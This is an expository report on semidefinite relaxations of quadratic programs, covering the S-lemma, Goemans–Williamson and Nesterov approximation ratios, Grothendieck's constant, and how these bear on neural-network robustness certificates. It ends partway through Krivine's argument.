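# How far semidefinite relaxations can be from the true optimum as quadratic constraints are added, and what this says about neural network certificates

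## Quadratic problems, semidefinite relaxations and the approximation ratio

A quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP) is the problem of maximizing a quadratic function subject to quadratic inequalities or equations. Such problems arise in circuit layout, control engineering, graph theory and the verification of neural networks. No known method solves all of them exactly in reasonable time, so people often settle for an upper bound. They can get one by solving a semidefinite relaxation, an easier, convex problem whose value is always at least the true maximum. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved that for one well-known graph problem the relaxation overshoots by at most a factor of about 1.138, and many papers have since studied how large the overshoot can be for other problems. Computer scientists now use the same relaxations to prove that small changes to an input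 cannot change a neural network's answer. If the relaxation overshoots, it may fail to certify a network that is in fact robust.

In symbols, a QCQP is

maximize f₀(x) = xᵀA₀x + 2b₀ᵀx + c₀

subject to fᵢ(x) = xᵀAᵢx + 2bᵢᵀx + cᵢ ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m,

where x is a vector of n real numbers and the Aᵢ are symmetric matrices. Two opposite inequalities make an equation, and Aᵢ = 0 makes a linear constraint. The form is very general. The equation xⱼ² = xⱼ forces xⱼ to be 0 or 1, so, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2023), in *Lectures on Modern Convex Optimization*, point out, every linear program with yes-or-no variables is a QCQP. One of their examples of a hard problem is simple to state: decide whether a pile of stones with whole-number weights splits into two heaps of equal weight. Even that is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems.

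A much smaller problem is enough to show how the relaxation works. Take a triangle and divide its three corners into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each corner a sign xᵢ = ±1 for its group, that is, impose xᵢ² = 1. The number of edges between the groups is then

½(1 − x₁x₂) + ½(1 − x₁x₃) + ½(1 − x₂x₃),

and the best possible value is 2, since two of the three corners must share a group.

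### From vectors to matrices

A quadratic form xᵀAx depends on x only through the products xᵢxⱼ, which are the entries of the matrix X = xxᵀ. The form equals Tr(AX), where the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, so it is linear in X. To include linear terms, we put a 1 in front of x before forming the products, which gives X a 1 in its top left corner and x along the rest of its first row. Every objective and constraint of the QCQP is then linear in X.

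The problem is still hard because X must come from a single vector. This means X must be positive semidefinite (vᵀXv is never negative for any vector v) and have rank one. The semidefinite relaxation keeps the first condition, which is convex, and drops the rank condition, which is not. Dropping a condition never removes candidates, so the relaxation's maximum is at least as large as the original. Parrilo (2006) observes in *Algebraic techniques and semidefinite optimization* that if the best X has rank one, the relaxation has solved the original problem.

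Every matrix the relaxation allows is positive semidefinite with a 1 in the corner, so it is the table of averages E[xᵢ] and E[xᵢxⱼ] for some random vector x. The relaxation therefore maximizes the average objective over random vectors that satisfy each constraint on average, though a single draw may violate all of them.

For the triangle, X is a 3×3 matrix with ones on the diagonal. The best X has −½ everywhere else, which gives a value of 3 · ½ · 1.5 = 2.25. This is a quarter more than the true optimum of 2, because three random numbers can all be negatively correlated with one another, while three signs cannot all differ.

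### Multipliers and the S-procedure

The same number also comes out of an attempt to prove an upper bound. Suppose someone wants to show that f₀(x) ≤ t for every feasible x. It is enough to find multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

t − f₀(x) + λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x) ≥ 0 for all x, feasible or not.

At a feasible x each term λᵢfᵢ(x) is zero or negative, so t − f₀(x) cannot be negative. The left side is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic function xᵀAx + 2bᵀx + c is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the matrix with c in the corner, b along the border and A in the remaining block is positive semidefinite, so finding the smallest such t is another semidefinite program. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that it is the dual of the lifted problem.

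Control engineers call this way of proving inequalities the S-procedure. According to *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007), Lur'e and Postnikov probably first used it in practice in the 1940s to study the stability of nonlinear systems (the S stands for stability), about thirty years before Yakubovich developed its theory.

A dual solution is a proof that a sceptic can check without trusting the solver. For the triangle the whole proof fits on a line. With multiplier ¼ on each equation xᵢ² = 1,

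2.25 − (edges between groups) = ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² + ¼(3 − x₁² − x₂² − x₃²).

The last term vanishes when the variables are signs, and the square is never negative, so no division cuts more than 2.25 edges. This bound is loose because a sum of three signs is odd, so its square is at least 1, which would lower the bound to 2. Multipliers on xᵢ² = 1 cannot make use of the sum being odd.

Any feasible choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. The best dual bound is guaranteed to equal the relaxation's value only under a further condition, usually strict feasibility, which requires some X that satisfies the inequalities with a margin and has only positive eigenvalues. Relaxations for neural networks do not always meet this condition. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured this margin on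 small networks with 20 neurons per layer. On networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it shrank from about 2·10⁻⁵ at two layers to 4·10⁻⁹ at eight, and from ten layers on it was zero to within numerical error. The bounds remain valid in such cases, but solvers have trouble finding good ones.

### One constraint and several

With a single constraint (m = 1), the relaxation's value equals the true maximum if that maximum is finite and some x has f₁(x) < 0. This is the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971, and it requires no convexity.

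The reason is a lemma about splitting matrices. Every positive semidefinite X is a sum of rank-one pieces ppᵀ. Suppose X satisfies the constraint Tr(GX) ≤ 0, but one piece p has pᵀGp > 0 while another piece q has qᵀGq < 0. Since the form changes sign between p and q, it is zero at some mixture (p + sq)/√(1 + s²). Replacing p by this mixture and q by (q − sp)/√(1 + s²) leaves the sum of the two pieces unchanged. After finitely many such steps, every piece satisfies the constraint on its own. If X beats some target value t, then at least one piece does too, and dividing that piece by its first coordinate gives a feasible vector for the original problem. (If the first coordinate is zero, a small shift towards the strictly feasible point makes it nonzero.) *Extending Exact Convex Relaxations of Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (2025) builds on the same lemma to find special families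 of problems with more constraints where the relaxation is still exact.

With two constraints the argument fails, because one number s cannot in general bring two forms to zero at once. The theorem fails too, as Pólik and Terlaky show with a counterexample that has two constraints and a strictly feasible point. Another of their examples shows how large the loss can be. If u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, then uv ≥ 1. A proof with multipliers subtracts multiples of the constraints from uv, which leaves the quadratic part uv − λ₁u² − λ₂v². No choice of λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 makes this nonnegative for all u and v. That is true whatever the constant on the right, so the method cannot prove even uv ≥ −1000, and the relaxation's minimum is minus infinity although the true minimum is 1.

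The outcome depends on how one writes the constraints. Parrilo's version of the relaxation also multiplies linear constraints in pairs. In the example, this adds uv ≥ 0, which is redundant for u and v but restricts X, and the relaxed minimum rises from minus infinity to 0, still short of 1. Researchers continue to strengthen network relaxations in this way; *(DNN)^2* (2026) uses "doubly nonnegative" matrices, which are positive semidefinite and have no negative entries.

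### The approximation ratio

Write OPT for the true maximum of a QCQP and SDP for the maximum of its semidefinite relaxation. Always OPT ≤ SDP. The relaxation gap is the difference or the quotient of the two on one particular instance; for the triangle the quotient is 2.25/2 = 1.125. An approximation ratio belongs to a whole class of problems. It is a number α, at least 1, such that

OPT ≤ SDP ≤ α·OPT

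for every instance in the class. Half the literature states the reciprocal: Parrilo writes Goemans and Williamson's constant as 0.878, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski as 1.138, and they mean the same theorem. With α at least 1, a larger ratio always means a weaker guarantee.

Adding a constant to the objective changes the ratio of SDP to OPT, even though the best division stays the same. Removing the constant 3/2 from the triangle's objective lowers OPT to 0.5 and SDP to 0.75, which raises the ratio from 1.125 to 1.5. If the shift takes OPT to zero while SDP stays positive, no finite α is large enough. A theorem about ratios therefore needs conditions on the objective as well as the constraints, usually that the objective has no linear terms and that its maximum cannot be negative.

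Nearly every proof of such a theorem avoids the need to know OPT by rounding, which turns the optimal matrix X, usually at random, into a vector x that satisfies the original constraints. If the average value of f₀(x) is at least SDP/α, then some feasible vector reaches SDP/α, so OPT is at least SDP/α and SDP ≤ α·OPT. Without linear terms, the natural starting point is a Gaussian random vector ξ with covariance matrix X, because the average of ξᵀA₀ξ is then exactly Tr(A₀X) = SDP. But ξ satisfies the constraints only on average, so one has to repair it, by taking the sign of each coordinate when the constraints are xᵢ² = 1, or by shrinking the whole vector when they are upper limits on quadratic forms. The ratio α measures how much this repair reduces the objective. The number of constraints might matter because a vector subject to a thousand limits has to shrink enough to satisfy the one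 it violates most.

In the triangle, rounding removes exactly the relaxation's excess over the true optimum. The matrix X corresponds to three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to each other. With probability one, a random line through the centre leaves two vectors on one side and one on the other, so the rounded division cuts 2 edges, which is the optimum.

A ratio covers the worst instance in its class, and a typical instance may be much better. A small gap on a few instances, in turn, doesn't show that the gap is small across the class. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski discuss a case that illustrates both points. The stability number of a graph is the size of the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them, and a semidefinite relaxation due to László Lovász bounds it from above. The bound is exact for perfect graphs, but for random graphs with n nodes it typically exceeds the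 stability number by a factor at least of the order of √n/ln n. This factor grows without limit, so no constant α covers all graphs.

### Neurons as quadratic constraints

A neuron in a feed-forward network computes a weighted sum y = wᵀx + b of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it. The commonest choice is the ReLU, z = max(0, y). Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, turned networks of such neurons into QCQPs by noticing that z = max(0, y) is the same as

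z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or y, and the two inequalities pick the larger, so the encoding is exact. The input constraints are also quadratic, since l ≤ x ≤ u means (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. The objective is the score of some wrong class minus the score of the right one, which is linear in the last layer's activations. If its upper bound is below zero for every wrong class, then no input in the box changes the network's answer, and the bounds are a certificate of this. A loose bound can fail to certify a network that is in fact robust, but it never certifies one wrongly. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) derives certificates from the dual side, using the S-procedure with multipliers on the same three conditions and some further ones.

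Another kind of certificate limits the network's sensitivity, that is, its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. Here one compares two inputs. Let Δy be the resulting change in the neuron's weighted sum and Δz the change in its output. If the slope of the activation function always lies between a and b, then

(Δz − a·Δy)(Δz − b·Δy) ≤ 0.

For the ReLU, a = 0 and b = 1. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, add up these inequalities with multipliers to get a bound called LipSDP. Unlike the three ReLU conditions, the slope inequality describes the ReLU only partially, because many other functions also satisfy it. A Lipschitz bound can therefore be loose because of the description of the neurons, the relaxation, or both, and a ratio between SDP and OPT measures only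 the looseness from the relaxation. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the multiplier step the "lossy S-procedure".

The 2019 version of LipSDP also put multipliers on pairs of neurons, but the inequality it used for pairs is false. For example, if the weighted sums entering two ReLU neurons both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, the outputs rise by 1 and 0. The difference between the outputs changes while the difference between the sums stays the same, which no slope bound allows. More recent statements, such as the one in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), use a diagonal matrix with one multiplier per neuron.

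A network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons has 1,500 hidden neurons, so the exact ReLU description gives 1,500 quadratic equations and 3,000 linear inequalities. If the inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, the box around the input adds 784 quadratic inequalities, and the usual relaxation adds 1,500 more that confine each hidden neuron to a range computed beforehand. The total is 6,784 constraints on a matrix X with 2,285 rows. The slope description has 1,500 quadratic inequalities and one limit on the size of the input change. The S-lemma allows only one constraint, so it doesn't help with either description. Does the possible gap between SDP and OPT grow with the number of constraints?

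## Constant ratios for sign variables: Goemans–Williamson and Nesterov

The gap need not grow with the number of constraints. When the constraints are x₁² = 1, …, xₙ² = 1, so every variable is a sign, two theorems bound SDP/OPT by constants independent of n. Goemans and Williamson's constant is about 1.138 and applies to maximum cut on graphs with nonnegative edge weights. Nesterov's is π/2, about 1.571, and applies to maximizing any positive semidefinite quadratic form. Both proofs turn the matrix X into signs in the same way and are short enough to give in full.

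### Max-Cut with unit vectors

Max-Cut is the triangle problem of the previous section on an arbitrary graph. Each edge between nodes i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and the task is to split the nodes into two groups so that the edges running between the groups have the largest possible total weight:

maximize Σ wᵢⱼ · ½(1 − xᵢxⱼ) subject to xᵢ² = 1 for i = 1, …, n,

where the sum runs over the edges. The problem is NP-complete even if all weights are 1. Flipping a coin for each node cuts half the total weight on average, and for almost twenty years nobody could guarantee a better constant. The proofs of that period compared the cut they found with the total weight of all edges. In a large complete graph the total is nearly twice the best cut, so no such comparison can guarantee more than one half.

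Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, compared the cut with SDP instead. A positive semidefinite X factors as BᵀB. If its diagonal entries are all 1, the columns of B are unit vectors v₁, …, vₙ with Xᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ, so the relaxation is

maximize Σ wᵢⱼ · ½(1 − vᵢ·vⱼ) over unit vectors v₁, …, vₙ.

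A sign is a unit vector in one dimension, and the relaxation allows unit vectors in up to n dimensions. Its objective is larger when neighbouring nodes are farther apart on the sphere. Charles Delorme and Svatopluk Poljak had already proposed an eigenvalue upper bound on Max-Cut that equals the value of this relaxation. The bound worked very well in their experiments, but they could not prove that it was always within a factor smaller than 2 of the optimum.

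### Rounding with a random hyperplane

To recover signs from the vectors, we draw a vector r with independent standard Gaussian entries and set xᵢ = sign(vᵢ·r). The hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to r divides the nodes into two groups. The numbers ξᵢ = vᵢ·r are jointly Gaussian with covariance X, so this is the Gaussian rounding described earlier, with the sign function as the repair.

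If the angle between vᵢ and vⱼ is θ, the hyperplane separates them with probability θ/π. The hyperplane meets the plane containing the two vectors in a line through the origin, and by symmetry every direction of that line is equally likely. The possible directions cover an angle of π, and the line separates the vectors exactly when it runs through the wedge of angle θ between them.

So an edge whose vectors form the angle θ adds wᵢⱼ·θ/π to the expected cut, while it adds wᵢⱼ·½(1 − cos θ) to SDP. The quotient of the two is

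q(θ) = 2θ / (π(1 − cos θ)).

| Angle θ | Share in SDP, ½(1 − cos θ) | Probability of a cut, θ/π | q(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.250 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 133.56° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.879 |
| 144° | 0.905 | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The quotient is at least 1 for angles up to 90°, so only larger angles can cause a loss. Setting its derivative to zero gives cos θ + θ sin θ = 1, which has the solution θ₀ = 2.331122 radians, or 133.56°. To see that this is the minimum, note that 1 − cos θ is concave between 90° and 180°, so it lies on or below its tangent at θ₀. By the equation for θ₀, that tangent is the line θ sin θ₀, so q(θ) ≥ 2/(π sin θ₀), which is slightly more than 0.87856.

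Multiplying this inequality by wᵢⱼ and summing over the edges shows that the expected weight of the cut is at least 0.87856·SDP. Some cut weighs at least as much as the average, so OPT ≥ 0.87856·SDP, which means SDP is at most about 1.138·OPT.

That multiplication is the only step of the proof that needs nonnegative weights. Multiplying by a negative weight reverses the inequality, so the proof would need an upper bound on q(θ), and none exists. For example, two vectors 0.1 radians apart contribute 0.0025 to the relaxation per unit of weight, but the hyperplane separates them with probability 0.032, almost thirteen times as much. A negative edge can therefore reduce the rounded solution's expected value far more than the relaxation's. For graphs with negative weights, Goemans and Williamson proved that SDP − N ≤ 1.138·(OPT − N), where N is the sum of the negative weights. When OPT is small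 compared with |N|, this inequality gives only a weak bound on SDP/OPT.

### The triangle and the 5-cycle

The triangle has SDP = 9/4 and OPT = 2, a ratio of 1.125. It corresponds to the 120° row of the table, and rounding recovers its optimum.

The 5-cycle, a ring of five nodes with unit weights, is slightly worse. Signs cannot alternate all the way round an odd ring, so OPT = 4. The relaxation puts the five vectors in a plane, with neighbours 144° apart, and obtains

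SDP = 5 · ½(1 − cos 144°) = (25 + 5√5)/8 ≈ 4.52,

a ratio of about 1.131. An eigenvalue shows that no other arrangement does better. Let M be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is 2 cos 144°, so Tr(MX) ≥ 5 · 2 cos 144° for every X with ones on the diagonal. Half of Tr(MX) is the sum of the Xᵢⱼ over the edges, and the planar vectors reach the lower limit of that sum. Rounding cuts each edge with probability 0.8 and so again gives the optimum of 4 on average.

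Longer odd rings have smaller gaps because the angle between neighbours gets closer to 180°. With seven nodes the ratio is about 1.109. This is consistent with a refined bound that Goemans and Williamson proved for cases where SDP is a large share t of the total weight. If t is at least 0.845, then OPT is at least SDP · arccos(1 − 2t)/(πt), which approaches SDP as t approaches 1. Odd rings with five or more nodes meet this bound with equality, so it is the best possible bound for those values of t.

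### Positive semidefinite objectives

Nesterov's theorem is about a different objective: maximize xᵀAx over vectors of signs, where A is positive semidefinite. The relaxation maximizes Tr(AX) over positive semidefinite X with ones on the diagonal, and the rounding is the same. Two rounded signs agree with probability 1 − θ/π and differ with probability θ/π, and θ = arccos Xᵢⱼ = π/2 − arcsin Xᵢⱼ, so

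E[xᵢxⱼ] = 1 − 2θ/π = (2/π) · arcsin Xᵢⱼ.

Write arcsin[X] for the matrix whose entries are arcsin Xᵢⱼ. The expected value of the rounded solution is then (2/π)·Tr(A·arcsin[X]).

The edge-by-edge argument no longer works because A can have off-diagonal entries of both signs. Alon and Naor (2006), in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality*, explain that even if rounding approximates every term well, large positive and negative terms may nearly cancel, while their errors need not. The argument therefore has to compare X and arcsin[X] as whole matrices. Nesterov (1998), in *Global Quadratic Optimization via Conic Relaxation*, does this using the fact that arcsin[X] − X is positive semidefinite.

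The fact follows from the power series

arcsin t − t = t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …,

in which every coefficient is positive. It is therefore enough that the matrix with entries (Xᵢⱼ)ᵏ is positive semidefinite for every k. Take k independent Gaussian vectors, each with covariance X, and multiply them together coordinate by coordinate to get a random vector y. By independence, E[yᵢyⱼ] = (Xᵢⱼ)ᵏ. A table of such averages is always positive semidefinite, because vᵀE[yyᵀ]v is the average of the square (vᵀy)².

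The rest is one line. If A and B are both positive semidefinite, then Tr(AB) ≥ 0, since B is a sum of pieces ppᵀ and each of them contributes pᵀAp ≥ 0. With B = arcsin[X] − X and the optimal X,

E[xᵀAx] = (2/π)·Tr(A·arcsin[X]) ≥ (2/π)·Tr(AX) = (2/π)·SDP.

Some vector of signs does at least as well as the average, so SDP ≤ (π/2)·OPT.

There is a second way to see the key step, which Alon and Naor take from a 1974 proof by Ronald Rietz. Compare the Gaussian vector ξ with its rounded version, scaled up by √(π/2), and call the difference w, so that wᵢ = ξᵢ − √(π/2)·sign(ξᵢ). A short calculation with E[ξᵢ·sign(ξⱼ)] = √(2/π)·Xᵢⱼ gives

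(π/2)·E[xᵀAx] = Tr(AX) + E[wᵀAw].

The last term is the objective evaluated at the rounding error, so it cannot be negative when the objective is positive semidefinite. It also follows that arcsin[X] − X is the covariance matrix of w. Rietz found the constant π/2 while studying Grothendieck's inequality, more than twenty years before Nesterov brought it into optimization. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) lists "the π/2 theorem" among Nesterov's main results.

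Max-Cut is a special case. The weight of a cut equals ¼ Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)², which is a positive semidefinite form if the weights are nonnegative. Nesterov's theorem therefore applies, but it gives only a ratio of π/2 ≈ 1.571. Goemans and Williamson get 1.138 because they also use the form's off-diagonal entries all having the same sign. *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) presents the two theorems as one inequality for two families of matrices, all positive semidefinite ones and those that come from graphs. Some graphs with a few negative weights still have a positive semidefinite form, so the π/2 ratio holds for them even though 1.138 is not guaranteed.

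Shifting the diagonal of an indefinite matrix A to make it positive semidefinite does not preserve the theorem's constant ratio. Since xᵢ² = 1, adding numbers to the diagonal only adds a constant C to the objective, and a large enough C makes any symmetric matrix positive semidefinite. But the theorem then gives SDP + C ≤ (π/2)(OPT + C), which allows SDP to exceed OPT by up to 0.571·(OPT + C). When C is much larger than OPT, this does not usefully bound SDP/OPT. Nesterov's general theorem for indefinite matrices therefore measures the error against the range of the objective, a weaker kind of guarantee that matters later for network certificates.

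### Why the number of constraints drops out

The constants do not depend on the number of sign constraints. The Max-Cut proof considers each edge separately and uses only the angle between that edge's two vectors. In Nesterov's proof, the comparison between arcsin[X] and X holds for matrices of every size, because the argument multiplies Gaussian vectors coordinate by coordinate, which works for any number of coordinates.

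Both proofs benefit from rounding each coordinate separately. Setting xᵢ to the sign of ξᵢ ensures xᵢ² = 1 regardless of the other coordinates. If one instead shrank the whole vector ξ until every coordinate lay between −1 and 1, the objective would shrink by a factor of about the largest ξᵢ². The largest of n independent squared Gaussians grows like 2 ln n, which is 4.6 for n = 10 and 18.4 for n = 10,000.

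The guarantee is slightly better for problems with few variables. The relaxation always has an optimal X whose rank ℓ satisfies ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2 ≤ n, so its unit vectors fit into 4 dimensions for n = 10 and into 140 for n = 10,000. *A sub-constant improvement in approximating the positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem* (Frostig, 2014) uses this to raise the guaranteed fraction of SDP from 2/π to 2/π plus a term of order 1/√n. It also gives instances on which OPT/SDP exceeds 2/π only by about n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. The extra term vanishes as n grows, so the bound on SDP/OPT that holds for all n is still π/2.

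### Constraints on the squared variables

The argument covers far more than signs. Nesterov's 1998 paper allows any constraints of the form

(x₁², …, xₙ²) ∈ F,

where F is a closed, bounded, convex set that contains a vector with only positive entries. If F is the single point (1, …, 1), the variables are signs. If F consists of all vectors with entries between 0 and 1, the feasible set is the box −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1. A thousand inequalities of the form a₁x₁² + … + aₙxₙ² ≤ 1 also fit, and so does |x₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ|ᵖ ≤ 1 for any p ≥ 2. The relaxation asks that the diagonal of X lie in F.

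To round X, we set dᵢ = √Xᵢᵢ and write Xᵢⱼ = dᵢYᵢⱼdⱼ, where Y has ones on its diagonal. We round Y to signs σᵢ as before and take xᵢ = dᵢσᵢ. The constraints involve only the squares xᵢ², and xᵢ² = Xᵢᵢ because σᵢ² = 1, so x satisfies all of them. The objective stays positive semidefinite when we absorb the factors dᵢ into it, so the comparison with arcsin[Y] again gives SDP ≤ (π/2)·OPT, no matter how many inequalities describe F.

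Yinyu Ye reached similar results in 1997, before Nesterov's general version, first for variables with upper and lower bounds and then for simple quadratic constraints. Nesterov, Wolkowicz and Ye, in *Semidefinite Programming Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization*, state Ye's guarantee as a range-based accuracy of 4/7 for objectives that may be indefinite. Nesterov's own theorem gives almost the same number, π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571.

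A single linear equation can make the method fail. Nesterov shows this with a general construction, but a simpler example has three sign variables with x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ = 3. Only (1, −1, 1) satisfies this equation, so the positive semidefinite objective (x₁ − x₃)² has OPT = 0. The relaxation Nesterov considers squares the equation and requires only that (x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃)² equal 9 on average. Choosing (−1, −1, 1) with probability ⅔ and (−1, 1, 1) with probability ⅓ meets this requirement, since the squares are 1 and 25. The objective is 4 at both points, so SDP = 4 and no finite ratio exists.

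Flipping the sign of one variable changes any linear term in that variable and any product of it with a different variable. The ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0 contains the product zy, so Nesterov's theorem does not apply to it.

### Whether the constants are the best possible

A bound proved by rounding may overstate the gap between the relaxation and the optimum. Howard Karloff built graphs for which SDP = OPT, although random-hyperplane rounding achieves only about 0.878 of the optimum. O'Donnell and Krishnaswamy (2008), in *Gaps for Max-Cut*, describe a version in which the nodes are the corners of a high-dimensional cube and the edges join corners that differ in about 84.5% of their coordinates. Dividing the corners by the value of one coordinate cuts 84.5% of the edges, which equals SDP. The corners, scaled to unit length, are also an optimal solution of the relaxation, but a random hyperplane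 cuts only 74.2% of the edges on average. Karloff's graphs show that the analysis of the rounding is tight, but they leave open whether SDP can be 1.138 times OPT. For several years the largest known gap was 1.131, for the 5-cycle. Delorme and Poljak had proved that planar graphs cannot have a larger gap than this.

Feige and Schechtman (2002), in *On the optimality of the random hyperplane rounding technique for MAX CUT*, showed that the Goemans–Williamson guarantee is tight. Their graph has the points of a high-dimensional sphere as nodes, and an edge joins two points if the angle between them is at least about 133.56°, the angle at which q(θ) is smallest. Because the dimension is high, nearly every edge has an angle close to this minimum. The points are feasible unit vectors for the relaxation, so SDP is at least about 0.845 of the total edge weight.

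The hard part is to show that no division of the sphere cuts more edges than a hyperplane does. Feige and Schechtman proved that a spherical cap cuts the most edges among all sets of the same area. A reflection argument then shows that a hemisphere cuts at least as many edges as any smaller cap. A hemisphere cuts about 0.742 of the edges, so OPT/SDP is about 0.742/0.845 ≈ 0.878. To get a finite graph with nearly the same ratio, they split the sphere into tiny cells and kept one point from each. With a high enough dimension and small enough cells, SDP/OPT can be made as close to 1.138 as desired.

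High dimension is essential here. The critical angle is 1.44° short of 135°, which is three eighths of a full turn. On a circle, dividing the circumference into eight equal arcs and assigning them alternately to the two groups cuts every edge of exactly 135° and about 97% of the edges at the critical angle, compared with 74% for a line through the centre.

Random points on a sphere also show that π/2 is the best constant for positive semidefinite objectives. Alon and Naor note that Grothendieck had proved the corresponding lower bound in his own setting. Take m random unit vectors u₁, …, uₘ in d dimensions, with m much larger than d, and let Aᵢⱼ = uᵢ·uⱼ/m². For signs x, the objective xᵀAx is the squared length of the average of the vectors xᵢuᵢ. The best signs turn all the vectors towards a common direction c, so OPT is about the square of the average of |c·u|, which is close to 2/(πd) for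 large d. The relaxation can use the uᵢ as its unit vectors, and its value is then the average of (uᵢ·uⱼ)², about 1/d. The ratio of this value to OPT approaches π/2 as d grows. It is π²/8 ≈ 1.23 in two dimensions and 4/3 in three.

These instances show the limits of one relaxation, and a stronger one may do better on them or on others. Any three signs satisfy xᵢxⱼ + xⱼxₖ + xᵢxₖ ≥ −1, because among three nodes at most two pairs can lie in different groups. This inequality is linear in X, so one can add it to the relaxation for every three nodes. It expresses the fact that a sum of three signs is odd, which the multipliers in the previous section could not use. Adding these inequalities closes the gap for the triangle and the 5-cycle, but Feige and Schechtman showed that a constant gap remains on other graphs. The hardness results later in this report address whether an entirely different efficient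 method could beat the constants.

For many graphs the original relaxation is already better than 1.138. The Max-Cut analysis is tight only if practically every edge that contributes to SDP has an angle of 133.56°, and George, Louis and Paul (2025), in *Triangles Improve 0.878 Approximation for Maxcut*, noticed that triangles rule this out. For three unit vectors,

0 ≤ ‖v₁ + v₂ + v₃‖² = 3 + 2(cos θ₁₂ + cos θ₁₃ + cos θ₂₃),

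so the three cosines add up to at least −3/2 and at least one angle is 120° or less. The edge with that angle adds at most 0.75 to SDP, clearly less than the critical 0.845. Suppose a fixed share of all edges falls short in this way while the average over all edges is still near 0.845. Then a fixed share of the other edges must lie well above 0.845, where the hyperplane loses less.

If the average is well above 0.845, Goemans and Williamson's refinement already gives a better constant. If it is well below, George and colleagues use a rounding method by Uri Zwick, which first turns the vectors partway towards new, mutually perpendicular directions. This helps with edges whose two vectors coincide, which a hyperplane can cut only after the turn. Altogether, the guaranteed fraction rises above 0.878 by at least a constant times (T/E)², where E is the number of edges and T the largest number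 of triangles that share no edge. The gain is a fixed amount for any class of graphs in which T is a fixed share of E. One such class is the graphs whose edges join overlapping discs of equal size in the plane, provided the average disc overlaps enough others.

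## Other objectives over signs: Grothendieck's constant and logarithmic growth

Under the constraints xᵢ² = 1, whether the ratio stays below a constant depends on the objective. Nesterov's bound of π/2 holds for positive semidefinite objectives, and Goemans and Williamson's bound of 1.138 holds for nonnegative edge weights. If each term of the objective multiplies a sign from one set by a sign from a separate set, the ratio is at most 1.78 for any number of variables. If the objective is an arbitrary indefinite form with zeros on the diagonal, the worst ratio grows like ln n, where n is the number of variables.

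### Two separate sets of signs

A bilinear objective has two groups of variables and contains only products between the groups:

maximize Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ over signs x₁, …, xₘ and y₁, …, yₙ,

where A is any real matrix. The relaxation replaces the signs with unit vectors uᵢ and vⱼ and maximizes Σ Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ). One use is the cut norm of a matrix, the largest absolute sum of entries that one can reach by choosing some rows and some columns. Khot and Naor (2011), in *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization*, show that it is exactly a quarter of such a maximum for a matrix with one more row and one more column.

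Replacing x by −x reverses the sign of the objective, so the form is indefinite unless A is zero, and the π/2 theorem does not apply. A small example already has a larger gap than any Max-Cut instance:

x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ − x₂y₂ = x₁(y₁ + y₂) + x₂(y₁ − y₂).

For signs, one of the two brackets is 0 and the other is ±2, so OPT = 2. Unit vectors v₁ and v₂ can instead be perpendicular. Then v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ both have length √2, and u₁ and u₂ can point along them. This gives SDP = 2√2 and a ratio of about 1.414.

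Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1953, in the language of functional analysis, that some constant K satisfies SDP ≤ K·OPT for every matrix A of every size. The smallest such K is Grothendieck's constant, K_G.

Hyperplane rounding gives a quick proof that K_G is finite. As in the previous section, E[xᵢyⱼ] = (2/π)·arcsin t = (2/π)·(t + t³/6 + …), now with t = uᵢ·vⱼ. The linear terms add up to (2/π)·SDP. For the higher powers, (uᵢ·vⱼ)ᵏ is itself an inner product of two unit vectors, which list all products of k entries of uᵢ and of vⱼ respectively, so the sum Σ Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)ᵏ lies between −SDP and SDP. The coefficients of the whole series add up to 1 because arcsin 1 = π/2, so those of the higher powers add up to 1 − 2/π. The higher powers therefore reduce the total by at most (1 − 2/π)·SDP. This leaves at least (2/π − (1 − 2/π))·SDP ≈ 0.273·SDP, so K_G is at most 3.66. This argument is the simplest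 case of a lemma in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026).

### Krivine's argument

In 1977 Jean-Louis Krivine found a way to remove the higher powers altogether, by changing the vectors before rounding them. Suppose new unit vectors u′ᵢ and v′ⱼ satisfy

u′ᵢ·v′ⱼ = sin(c·(uᵢ·vⱼ))

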